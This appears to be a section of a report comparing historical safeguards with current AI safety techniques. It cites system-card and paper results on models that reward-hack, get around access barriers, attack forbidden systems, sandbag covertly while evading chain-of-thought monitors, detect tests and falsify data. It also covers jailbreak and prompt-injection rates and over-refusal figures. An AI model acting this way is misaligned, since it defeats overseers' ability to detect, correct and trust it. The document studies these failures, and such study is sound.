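| High-pressure boilers | Before 1800 | Knowledge of why boilers burst, and proof that tests and valves would help | About 50 years | Used boilers whose safety valves crews could override | A strict inspection law and better pumps |
| Shared computers | 1970 | A way to show that a large operating system had no exploitable errors | 39 years for one small system, none yet for those in wide use | Isolated secret files and connected most other machines | Users accepted the risk |
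| Nuclear weapons | 1939 | Any way to protect a city | None after 87 years | Tried secrecy, then built the bomb | Governments' decisions |
| Nuclear test ban | 1958 | A way to tell small explosions from earthquakes | About 10 years | Banned other tests and continued underground | Politics |
| Recombinant DNA | 1974 | A bacterium that could not survive outside a laboratory | About 2½ years | Postponed the riskiest experiments | The danger proved small |
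| Ozone-destroying chemicals | 1974 | Safe, affordable substitutes | 17 years | Replaced them in American spray cans | An international treaty |
| Car exhausts | Early 1950s | A durable device for cleaning the exhaust | Over 20 years | Fitted weaker controls | A legal deadline and unleaded petrol |

Several of these dates are matters of judgement. Dating the nuclear warning from Szilard's patent would add five years, and dating the boiler warning from the Philadelphia proposals of 1817 would subtract about seventeen.

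### Patterns in the comparison

The best-supported pattern is that people finished a safeguard much faster once somebody had committed to having it. Most of the delay in these cases came before the commitment. After it, carmakers and DuPont each needed about five years, and the biologists needed about half as long. But each of these groups already knew roughly what the safeguard would look like, and the case of California's carmakers shows that a commitment can fail when the technology is further from ready.

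The biologists and the boiler inspectors also benefited from having a clear test of success. No test can show that a large operating system has no exploitable errors left, and no country can rehearse defending its cities against a full nuclear attack.

Immature technology was rarely the only reason safeguards came late. Congress waited sixteen years after the Franklin Institute's report to act, and many websites went without encryption long after it had become cheap. Anyone who claims that a safeguard was infeasible should therefore specify the period they mean.

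Other lessons rest on one case each. Only the biologists stopped and waited, and they had little to lose. The test ban is the only case where negotiators settled for a partial measure and much of the pressure for a full one then faded. The evidence that secrecy gains little time comes mainly from nuclear physics, where it also backfired. According to Issues in Science and Technology, Soviet physicists noticed that American papers on fission had become scarce, took this as confirmation that a bomb was possible, and pressed Moscow harder to take the possibility seriously.

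### Two more cases as a check

In 1978 NASA scientists Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais predicted that satellites would start to collide and that the fragments would make further collisions more likely. In 2009 a dead Russian satellite hit a working American one, producing roughly 2,000 pieces large enough to track.

Forty-eight years after the prediction, nobody routinely removes debris from orbit. Operators have some simple safeguards, such as venting leftover fuel so that old rocket stages don't explode. Removing a dead, tumbling object is harder. A few missions have tested parts of the job, and in 2022 a Chinese spacecraft towed a dead Chinese satellite out of the way. But each removal is expensive, everyone who uses the orbit shares the benefit, and a wreck remains under the jurisdiction of the country that registered it. Anyone with a good radar can verify that a dead satellite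 is gone, but that is evidently not enough if nobody has to pay for the removal.

Asteroids are a more encouraging case. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues proposed that an impact had killed the dinosaurs. In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one. The crash changed the time Dimorphos takes to complete an orbit by about 32 minutes, far more than the 73 seconds the mission needed to succeed.

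Showing that a spacecraft could deflect an asteroid took 42 years, with little urgency. Very large impacts are so rare that the delay probably did no harm. Astronomers can also often predict an asteroid's path decades ahead, and an asteroid doesn't change course to avoid a spacecraft. After one success, the method remains unproven for asteroids of other sizes and materials, but the case shows that people can build a safeguard before suffering the disaster it is meant to prevent.

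### How the choice of cases misleads

All nine cases are famous, which makes them a poor sample. People remember disasters and celebrated rescues, but they have much less reason to write about a danger for which engineers already had a safeguard, or a predicted danger that never occurred.

If historians write mostly about warnings that came true, their readers can greatly overestimate how often warnings are right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts give 200 warnings and 40 come true. If historians write about 30 of the true warnings and 5 of the false ones, their readers will conclude that six in seven warnings come true, when the real figure is one in five.

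The choice of cases also affects which lesson people draw. An article in Issues in Science and Technology compared nuclear secrecy and recombinant DNA with the lie detector, which American employers used on more than a million people a year by the early 1980s despite little evidence that it worked. The article concluded that experts cannot be left to police themselves. Comparing car exhausts and refrigerants would probably have led to a lesson about deadlines.

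Hindsight makes old warnings look clearer than they were. Szilard's patent and Watt's campaign are more convincing now than they could have been at the time. Historians can try to correct for this. In 2001, the European Environment Agency published case studies on hazards such as asbestos and overfishing. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* reports that the agency asked contributors to judge each case by the spirit of its time.

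The second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) added cases including leaded petrol and nuclear accidents. Slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) list the questions asked about each case, beginning with when the first plausible early warning came. That question is reasonable, but anyone who searches backwards from a known disaster will nearly always find someone who was worried.

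### How often warnings prove false

Every case study in the 2001 volume was about a danger that people ignored for too long. The editors had invited industry to submit cases of needless precaution, but none of the submissions seemed suitable. Edie mentions the millennium bug, the fear that computers would misread the year 2000, as a case the agency might examine later. It would be hard to judge, because programmers repaired a great deal of software beforehand, and the New Year would have been uneventful if the warning was false or if the repairs worked.

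The second volume tried to fill the gap with *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in which Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that somebody had called a regulatory false alarm. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk did not exist. They consulted reviews by international bodies first, then reviews by national bodies, then scientific journals.

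| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Action against one risk could create another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

One of the four false alarms was swine flu. In early 1976 a new strain infected twelve soldiers in New Jersey and killed one. Experts feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and the US government decided to vaccinate the whole population. The pandemic never came, but about 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials stopped the programme because of a rare nerve disease. The disease had appeared in 107 people and killed six, and it was at least five times as common among the vaccinated as among the unvaccinated.

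One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but others thought distributing it would then take too long. Hansen and Tickner doubt the decision was wrong given what people knew. They may be right, but storing the vaccine would have kept most of the protection at far less risk.

Food irradiation was a different kind of false alarm because irradiation is itself a safeguard, which kills germs in food. American regulators approved no new uses for more than a decade because of safety doubts that later reviews did not support. The other two false alarms were saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people, and a blight that did not ruin the 1971 maize harvest.

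#### Whether four in 88 is too few

Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced, but their method made false alarms hard to find. They usually left a case undecided when scientific panels disagreed about it, and they concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently. The 4 false alarms are about one in 22 of all the cases reviewed, but one in eight if one counts only the false alarms and the 28 real risks.

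The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox made a stronger criticism in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), a response to an earlier version of the review, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). He argued that this version counted some risks as real without evidence of harm, for instance by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. Such criteria could label even a nonexistent risk as real. The review also appeared in a collection designed to show the harm caused by ignoring warnings, which may have influenced its judgments of borderline cases.

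Even if the 88 cases were sorted perfectly, they could not show how often warnings come true. The list contains accusations of overreaction, most of them from a handful of critics, and it includes global warming and ozone depletion. The false-alarm count also excludes any warning that regulators ignored. Doctors found no good evidence that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, but that scare counts as an "unregulated alarm" because no government acted on it. Hansen and Tickner give good reason to distrust people who call a regulation hysterical, but no reason to assume that a particular warning about AI is correct.

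### Two readings of history for AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to change society about as much as electricity did, and slowly enough for safeguards to develop. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that people can stay in control without a technical breakthrough. Engineers already know many ways to handle unreliable systems, such as audits, automatic shut-offs and strict limits on what a system can access. Narayanan and Kapoor note that firms once competed by neglecting safety in steamboats, mining, meatpacking and early aviation, until regulation made them bear the costs.

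The details of the steamboat example are less comforting, because the first American law had no measurable effect and the second came fourteen years later. Narayanan and Kapoor do limit their claim to what they consider the median outcome, and they leave out military AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work at MIRI, argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI differs from those technologies in the ways that matter most. In an online supplement to the book, *Won’t there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, they compare AI developers to OceanGate, the company that took tourists to the wreck of the Titanic in its Titan submersible.

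OceanGate had fitted sensors to the carbon-fibre hull of its Titan submersible and said they would reveal any problem in time. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at the company recognised an emergency. The Titan made a few more deep dives, and in June 2023 it imploded, killing everyone aboard. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that AI developers are also taking measurements without a theory of which readings indicate danger. They compare the field to alchemy, where having half a dozen plans for making gold did not mean any of them could work.

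The Titan is a weak example of immaturity making safety measures infeasible, since it shows people ignoring a safeguard at least as clearly as it shows immature science. In 2018 OceanGate's director of marine operations warned that monitoring would not be enough and refused to approve crewed tests until someone had scanned the hull for flaws. The company fired him. The boiler test of 1852 also showed that not every safeguard needs a mature theory. But inspectors could rely on that test because a boiler that failed it hurt nobody, and engineers had thousands of boilers to learn from. Whether AI resembles the boilers depends on how fast it spreads, whether it reacts to its safeguards and whether people can recover from a failure.

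#### Speed

Narayanan and Kapoor have good evidence that important institutions adopt AI slowly. They looked at about 50 uses of software to predict individuals' behavior, such as who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Hospitals had reason to be cautious. One tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

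They also cite a survey from August 2024, now two years old, which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI but that its use took up only 0.5 to 3.5% of all working hours. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan told Mounk that he still expected the main effects to take decades. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. *AI is not normal technology* objects that a gradual start does not make AI similar to past technologies.

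A more serious difficulty is that harm can spread faster than useful applications. High-pressure boilers were exploding long before high-pressure steam transformed industry. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a version of this point in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), writing that an attacker need not wait for organisations to adopt anything. They estimate that models anyone can use are at most a few months behind the best ones.

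That is less time than people needed for any safeguard in the table. Narayanan and Kapoor would use it to strengthen the defences of hospitals, schools and power grids, and see little hope of keeping capable models out of circulation. Defenders can at least start before a particular model exists, because many of the weaknesses an attacker would use are already there. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect time for making medical AI safe, but it is weak evidence of how much time there is to prepare for a new kind of cyberattack.

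#### Systems that react to their safeguards

Unlike steam, some of the other dangers in the table could adapt to safety measures. Bacteria can reverse a mutation, intruders look for new holes, and a government might have hidden its bomb tests in caverns. Engineers have managed such problems, though usually at greater cost and with less certainty.

With AI, the system being tested may adapt to the test. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that a model that detects a test might hide worrying behaviour while keeping the tendency behind it. In experiments, current models have sometimes recognised tests. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody can yet tell how much of the alarming behaviour seen in laboratories is strategic and how much is a model playing the part of a dangerous AI. They consider this uncertainty a bad sign in itself, because it makes each warning easy to dismiss.

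Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem. In their view, a system would have to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone gave it important ones, and developers can inspect its internals. Testing on minor tasks works well against a system that is careless or takes orders too literally, since it will make mistakes early, but works badly against one that behaves well because the stakes are low or because it expects a test. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether people can learn to read a model's internals well enough to detect the second kind of system, which none of the historical cases can show.

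#### Whether there is a second try

Submarines became safe partly because early ones sank and engineers studied why. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody could do the same after losing control of an AI far more capable than people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many designs can keep actions reversible, and that institutions put several layers of control around important decisions. They also point to computer worms, which caused billions of dollars in damage before companies learned to write and update software more carefully.

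Some failures are recoverable and others are irreversible, so the better historical analogy depends on the danger. People can recover from most cyberattacks, even severe ones. Once thousands of strangers have copied a model's weights, nobody can recall them, although the harm may still be limited. Nobody has observed an irreversible loss of control over AI, so the argument that it could happen rests on theory. A long record of recoveries does not refute that argument, because only people whose societies survived can compile one.

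The two sides are closer on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, than their books and essays suggest. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan says that his framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. In September 2026 Anthropic published a chart of how much of its own research its models carry out, and Narayanan commented that it did not suggest such a change was close. He expects people to remain a bottleneck, which he considers good because every step that needs a person is also a chance to notice a mistake. But he thinks self-improvement with no people involved could break human control, and he would rather see governments regulate that process than limit computing power.

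## Experiments on how well AI safety techniques work

Only tests on AI models can show whether current safeguards work, though history can suggest how long a safeguard takes to build. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues listed five problems that they thought researchers could already experiment on. They expected these problems to matter more as AI systems learned more by trial and error, worked in more complicated surroundings and acted with less supervision.

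They illustrated each problem with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

| Problem | What the robot might do | The safeguard in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest route | Unproven, but improving fast |
| Reward hacking | Cover up a mess instead of cleaning it | Unproven |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away something valuable because nobody can check every decision | Missing for work that people cannot judge |
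| Safe exploration | Try out a wet mop on an electrical socket | Containment, unproven for the most capable models |
| Distributional shift | Use habits from the office in a factory, where they are dangerous | Unproven |

The last column is a judgement that relies heavily on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published when Astra was released in September 2026. The report compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has an interest in good results, but it also published several bad ones. The figures from outside testers come from OpenAI's summary of their findings.

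To limit side effects, Amodei and colleagues considered penalising a robot for any difference between the room's present and original states. But such a robot would also try to stop everyone else from changing the room. OpenAI takes a simpler approach. It trains its models to be careful and tells them when they must ask the user first. It tested this with office tasks designed to invite mistakes, such as buying something without permission. Sol caused an unintended outcome in 18.8% of runs and Astra in 3.4%. With instructions about when to ask, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%.

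Safe exploration now depends largely on sandboxes, closed-off computer environments where a model can make mistakes harmlessly. A model can escape a sandbox by exploiting flaws in its software, and Astra is very good at finding such flaws. OpenAI gave it 22 components like those in its own systems, and Astra broke into ten, compared with one for Sol. OpenAI says it surrounds such components with further layers of protection, and the security firm Irregular saw no successful attack by Astra on a fully hardened target, but a sandbox that was adequate for last year's model may still be inadequate for this year's.

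Distributional shift occurs when a system faces conditions unlike those it was trained on. To test for this, OpenAI built some evaluations after Astra's training ended. In one, the model met a barrier, such as being denied access to a file. The model Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%. The situations were mostly low-stakes, but 19% is a high rate for a model that is supposed to respect such barriers.

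Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system when checking its work takes too much time or money to do often. Developers now have AI models do much of the checking. This works if the checker can recognise a bad answer, but on some research questions neither people nor models can reliably do that.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the five problems on the 2016 list with real cases to find what the technical descriptions had left out. This check is useful because the list sorts accidents by where the system's design went wrong, so anyone who uses only the list will tend to see a technical problem even where somebody left a working safeguard unused.

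### Reward hacking

Developers train many models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards good results. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the intended task. For example, a model rewarded when its code passes a set of tests may find a way to pass them without solving the problem.

A small invented example shows why penalties help only up to a point. Suppose a model earns 1 point if its work passes and loses 1 point if someone catches it cheating. An honest attempt passes with probability h. Cheating always passes unless someone notices, which happens with probability p. Cheating then earns 1 − 2p points on average, so it pays whenever

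p < (1 − h) / 2.

When honest work succeeds 80% of the time, the developer has to catch only one cheat in ten to make honesty the better strategy, but when it succeeds 1% of the time, the developer has to catch almost half. The incentive to cheat is therefore greatest on the hardest tasks, and the penalty deters cheating only if the developer detects enough of it.

OpenAI tested its models on the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which a model has to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI also planted a second code on a nearby system that the models had no permission to attack. At its highest reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden system in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3% of runs.

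This is good evidence that training can reduce reward hacking beyond the cases a developer trains on. OpenAI had penalised cheating on other tasks but had not built training tasks to resemble this one. OpenAI warns that the test covered only two planted services and provides little evidence about other situations. Astra's written reasoning also often included the possibility that the task was impossible on purpose, which may have made it less likely to cheat.

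When Astra does cheat, it may be harder to catch. On coding tasks that nobody can complete honestly, its reasoning often described a workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, whereas Sol's reasoning more often described it openly as a way around a restriction. OpenAI does not think this is necessarily deliberate concealment, but it lowers p in the formula whatever the cause.

Developers have made reward hacking rarer, at least in tests. Amodei and colleagues also looked for an objective that a clever system could not game, but nobody knows how to write one for open-ended work.

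### Resisting misuse

To prevent misuse, a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and adds separate programs to detect dangerous requests and answers. Some check the conversation, while others monitor the model's internal activity. A jailbreak is an input that gets past the refusals. A related attack, prompt injection, hides instructions in material, such as a web page, that the model reads while doing a task for someone else.

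Defences against prompt injection have improved quickly. In OpenAI's own tests, the share of attacks that failed rose from 96.23% with Sol to 99.79% with Astra. But attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt independently had a 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and about an 88% chance in 1,000. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker learns from failures and a developer can ban the account.

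Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, directly measured the success of repeated attempts, using 1,810 attacks collected in earlier competitions. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 27.0% against Sol and 8.5% against Astra. This is a large improvement in one generation, but the failure rate is still too high for uses that require strong security.

Four private firms that specialise in jailbreaks looked for ones that would make Astra give serious help with forbidden tasks, and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches, which had access to Astra's private reasoning, did find new jailbreaks, and the company added defences against them. Part of this searching used about 200,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. OpenAI expects any model of this type to have some jailbreaks that work across many different requests,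 so it aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

A model that refuses more dangerous requests can also refuse more harmless ones. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave Astra a mix of both. Astra refused 82.9% of the dangerous requests, up from 66.2% for Sol, but answered only 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%.

Safeguards block more legitimate work in computer security, where defenders and attackers need much of the same help. Security staff often write a small working attack to confirm that a flaw is real. Astra completed 2.4% of requests for such attacks under its ordinary safeguards and 92% under a programme for users whose identity OpenAI has checked. The model evidently cannot distinguish defenders from attackers by the request alone, so the safeguard depends partly on checking identities.

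On this evidence, safeguards against misuse probably stop most casual attempts, but they remain unproven against someone with skill, money and time. They also work only while the developer controls access to the model.

### Filtering the training data

Refusals and filters give little protection once a model's weights are public, because users can remove them. The most promising safeguard for such models is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it.

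O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested data filtering in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They filtered out text that could help someone make biological weapons, then trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models knew much less about the subject and did no worse on unrelated tasks. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training.

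However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it, for example through a search tool, because filtering removes knowledge but leaves the model able to reason about what it reads. The models were also far smaller than frontier models, which might infer some of the missing knowledge.

Filtering training data suits dangers that depend on a narrow body of specialised facts. It is less likely to work against hacking, because a model that understands how to repair software already understands much of what an attacker needs. Filtering also has to happen before the main training, so a developer who discovers a danger later must retrain the model or do without filtering. It works for biological knowledge in small models, but it is unproven in frontier models and may provide no safeguard for general skills.

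### Training against deception

A model that deceives its developers could undermine every other safeguard, so researchers have tried to train models not to deceive. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They taught two OpenAI models written rules against covert action, which means deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to a task, and trained the models to reason about the rules before acting.

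Across 26 evaluations in situations unlike those used in training, the rate of covert action after training fell from 13% to 0.4% for the model o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini.

However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. The researchers altered this reasoning to see whether it affected the models' behavior. A model acted covertly less often when they made it more aware of being tested, and more often when they made it less aware. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models getting better at recognizing tests.

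A hypothetical example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it thinks a situation is real and 0.1% of the time when it thinks it is being tested. If it recognises half the tests, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of about 5%. If it later learns to recognise 99% of them, the measured rate will fall to about 0.2%, a 25-fold drop, even though its behaviour in the real world has not changed.

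#### Evaluation awareness in 2026

AI models now recognise more often that they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues list this among the main developments of the year before February 2026, and conclude that tests before release may now miss dangerous abilities. When Apollo tested Astra at its highest reasoning setting, the model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples. At the next-lower setting the rate was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5.

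In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo had only three days for testing, and it concluded that Astra showed so much awareness of being evaluated that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

OpenAI tried to get around the problem by making its tests more like real use. It took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its programming assistant, and had Astra and Sol each redo the last step in a simulated environment. A monitoring model checked for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without asking. It flagged Sol 73 times and Astra 34 times, or 53% fewer. If the flags are independent, random variation alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

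The simulation was fairly realistic. A judge asked to pick the real record from a pair, one real and one simulated, chose Astra's simulated record 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Astra mentioned being in a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. To check whether this explained the result, OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned being in a test, and the fall was about 57%. This is reassuring, but a model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

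Some of the missing flags could be misbehaviour that the monitor failed to detect. OpenAI identified misbehaviour in this experiment by judging the models' written reasoning, and it found separately that Astra's reasoning reveals less than Sol's. This is less of a concern for the ExploitGym test, where an attack on the forbidden system is visible in the model's actions.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found behaviour that fits less well with the general improvement. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated world where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked simulated outside software projects unrelated to the exercise. When the instructions explicitly ruled out using the internet, Astra did this in 2 of 500 runs.

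Astra often suspected that AISI's environment was a simulation, and sometimes gave correct reasons. If it attacks only what it correctly believes to be fake, the results are much less alarming. However, AISI noted that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly decided that parts of a real environment were simulated before exceeding their permitted limits. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is, and a model that mistakes a real environment for a test may do real damage.

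Training against deception greatly lowers the measured rate of deception. No one has proven that it lowers the real rate by as much, and more tests of the same kind will not settle the question while models keep getting better at recognising when they are being tested.

### Reading a model's chain of thought

One way to supervise a model that might deceive is to have a second model read its chain of thought. This takes few resources and can reveal intentions that the first model's actions do not. For instance, a model that fails a test may have lacked the ability or failed on purpose, and reading its reasoning may be the only way to tell which.

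Researchers foresaw that monitoring a model's reasoning might not last as a safeguard. In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called it valuable but "fragile", as Gizmodo reported when Astra came out. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol, but that its monitorability (how much its reasoning reveals about what it is doing) has decreased.

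OpenAI measured monitorability by giving Astra tasks and having a monitor answer questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. A monitor that saw only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with Sol, mostly because Astra writes less reasoning, and sometimes almost none. Much of the gap closed when Astra wrote at length, but on some tasks its reasoning still gave a plausible explanation that left out what had actually influenced its answer.

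Models writing out less of their reasoning is a problem only if they can solve problems without writing it out, and increasingly they can. AISI tested how difficult a mathematics problem each model could solve with no written reasoning. It measured difficulty by how long a problem takes a person. Sol solved half of the problems that take 3.6 minutes, and Astra solved half of those that take 30.9 minutes. Astra's figure may be too high if it had seen some of the problems in training.

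Astra also has more control over its private reasoning than GPT-5.5 or Sol. OpenAI asked models to follow odd rules in that reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters, while solving an unrelated problem. In reasoning of similar length (750 to 1,250 tokens), GPT-5.5 followed the rule in 1.7% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to keep incriminating thoughts out of it.

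OpenAI told two models, Sol and Astra, to do badly on purpose in a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and to hide it. Both lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. A monitor that read their chain of thought caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring system, which also sees the models' answers, caught almost none from either model. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to do this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

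This matters beyond chain-of-thought monitoring because developers choose a model's safeguards partly by testing its dangerous abilities. A model that can deliberately fail those tests without being caught could lead the developer to choose weaker safeguards.

#### What monitors still catch

These experiments mostly tested how well Astra can evade a monitor when told to, and there is much less evidence that it tries to do so unprompted. In the experiment that comes closest to showing this, OpenAI ordered Astra to attack a forbidden system and in some runs mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning. The monitor caught every successful attack in the runs without the mention but missed some in the runs with it, although nobody had asked Astra to hide anything. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught them all.

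Astra also seems unable to hide long reasoning inside innocent text. OpenAI asked it to secretly solve a hard mathematics problem while it worked on a programming task. The problems were ones that Astra needs between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor that saw its reasoning and actions detected this every time. So a complicated plot would probably still leave traces, and the greatest risk is from harmful acts simple enough to need no written reasoning.

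OpenAI does not know why monitorability fell. It is fairly confident that it did not directly reward or punish the contents of the chain of thought, which could teach a model to disguise its reasoning. During reinforcement learning, Astra became better at controlling its reasoning and at working without writing it down, so the decline may be a side effect of greater capability. OpenAI still released the model and is looking for ways to reverse the trend.

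The simple timing model of the race between safeguards and dangers is too optimistic in assuming that a safeguard stays ready once built. Chain-of-thought monitoring worked quite well on models from 2025 but works less well on a model from 2026. Monitoring actions as well makes up for some of the loss, but the safeguard is now less proven against subtle misbehaviour than it was before.

### Reading a model's internal activity

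If models can keep their thoughts out of their writing, developers will need to look for those thoughts elsewhere. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced a new interpretability tool, the Jacobian lens, and tried it on Anthropic's Claude models.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, its activity for a given word is a long list of numbers, h. The lens estimates which words that activity makes the model likely to say, now or later. First the researchers calculate how a small change in the activity at one layer would change the activity at the last layer, where the model chooses its words. They average this effect over many positions in a thousand texts, which gives one table of numbers, J, for each layer:

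J = average of (change in final activity ÷ change in h).

They then multiply h by J and convert the result into words the same way the model does at its last layer. The averaging removes effects specific to a single text and leaves what the activity generally makes the model more likely to say. The output is a short list of words. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" while the model counted, although the model wrote neither word.

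During some alignment tests, the lens also showed the words "fake" and "fictional", even when the model's answer gave no sign of suspicion. When the researchers suppressed the activity behind these words, the model sometimes showed malicious tendencies that it had not shown before. This supports the worry that models behave well in tests partly because they recognise them. A developer could check for this by repeating a test with that activity suppressed.

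In another experiment, the researchers examined models deliberately trained to misbehave. The lens showed "secretly" and "trick" in a model disposed to write malicious code, and "reward" and "bias" in one trained to exploit biases in how its answers were scored.

Gurnee and colleagues call the lens imperfect. Without an extension to the method, it finds only concepts that the model can express as a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in about the first third of the layers. It also shows only a small part of the model's internal activity. Anthropic reports that when researchers blocked this part, Claude still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts but lost its more advanced reasoning. The lens therefore covers the activity that deliberate scheming would probably need, but it might miss a harmful habit that requires no deliberation.

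The deliberately misaligned models are also an easy test, because the researchers knew what was wrong with them. To use the lens in a safety case, a developer would have to know how often it misses a bad intention and how often it raises a false alarm. For example, the word "trick" can appear because a model is planning a trick or because it has noticed one in the text it is reading.

The same research suggested a way to change a model's internal reasoning. The researchers trained a model to explain its ethical principles when interrupted, without training its behaviour in uninterrupted tasks. Its behaviour in those tasks improved anyway, and words such as "honest" appeared in the lens. Suppressing those words removed most of the improvement. Developers might be wise to use this method sparingly, because models trained to produce good lens readings may learn to reason in ways that the lens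 cannot detect.

The lens is the best evidence so far that people might learn to detect a model that only pretends to behave well, but it has not been proven as a safeguard.

### Automated safety research

The strongest evidence for optimism about these techniques comes from an Anthropic paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which tested whether AI systems could do the research themselves. For each of ten known failures, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 looked for a way to retrain a small model so that it failed less. The failures included deception, reward hacking, giving in to jailbreaks and sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user who is wrong.

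The automated researchers read a survey of earlier work. Then each proposed a method, wrote it up, trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip and received a score. They could read one another's results and continue for up to 48 hours, but they could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions. A monitor checked their code before each run.

The score was based on how much of the distance to a perfect result each method covered:

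share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model that improves from 60% to 70% on a test has closed a quarter of the gap to 100%. The researchers used three to five tests for each failure and combined the shares of the gap closed using a geometric mean (multiply the n shares and take the nth root). A method that produces no improvement on one test therefore scores zero overall, however well it does on the others. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's general abilities.

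The automated researchers made progress on all ten failures. For each failure, the best method also beat the untrained model on another test that the researchers had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they nearly always worked in longer conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour.

Chen and colleagues then compared these methods with the ideas of 28 human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair to the humans, who could not test and improve their ideas, while the automated result was the best of about 150 attempts. But the automated researchers cost about $4 an hour to run, while the humans earned $150.

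In another experiment, closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, using about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 brought the early version to an alignment score of 65%. The version Anthropic released, after full alignment training, scored 72%.

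These results weaken the claim that safety research must be slow. If they hold up, a developer who can measure a known failure may be able to reduce it within days at little cost. A developer who releases a model without reducing the failure would have left a safeguard unused.

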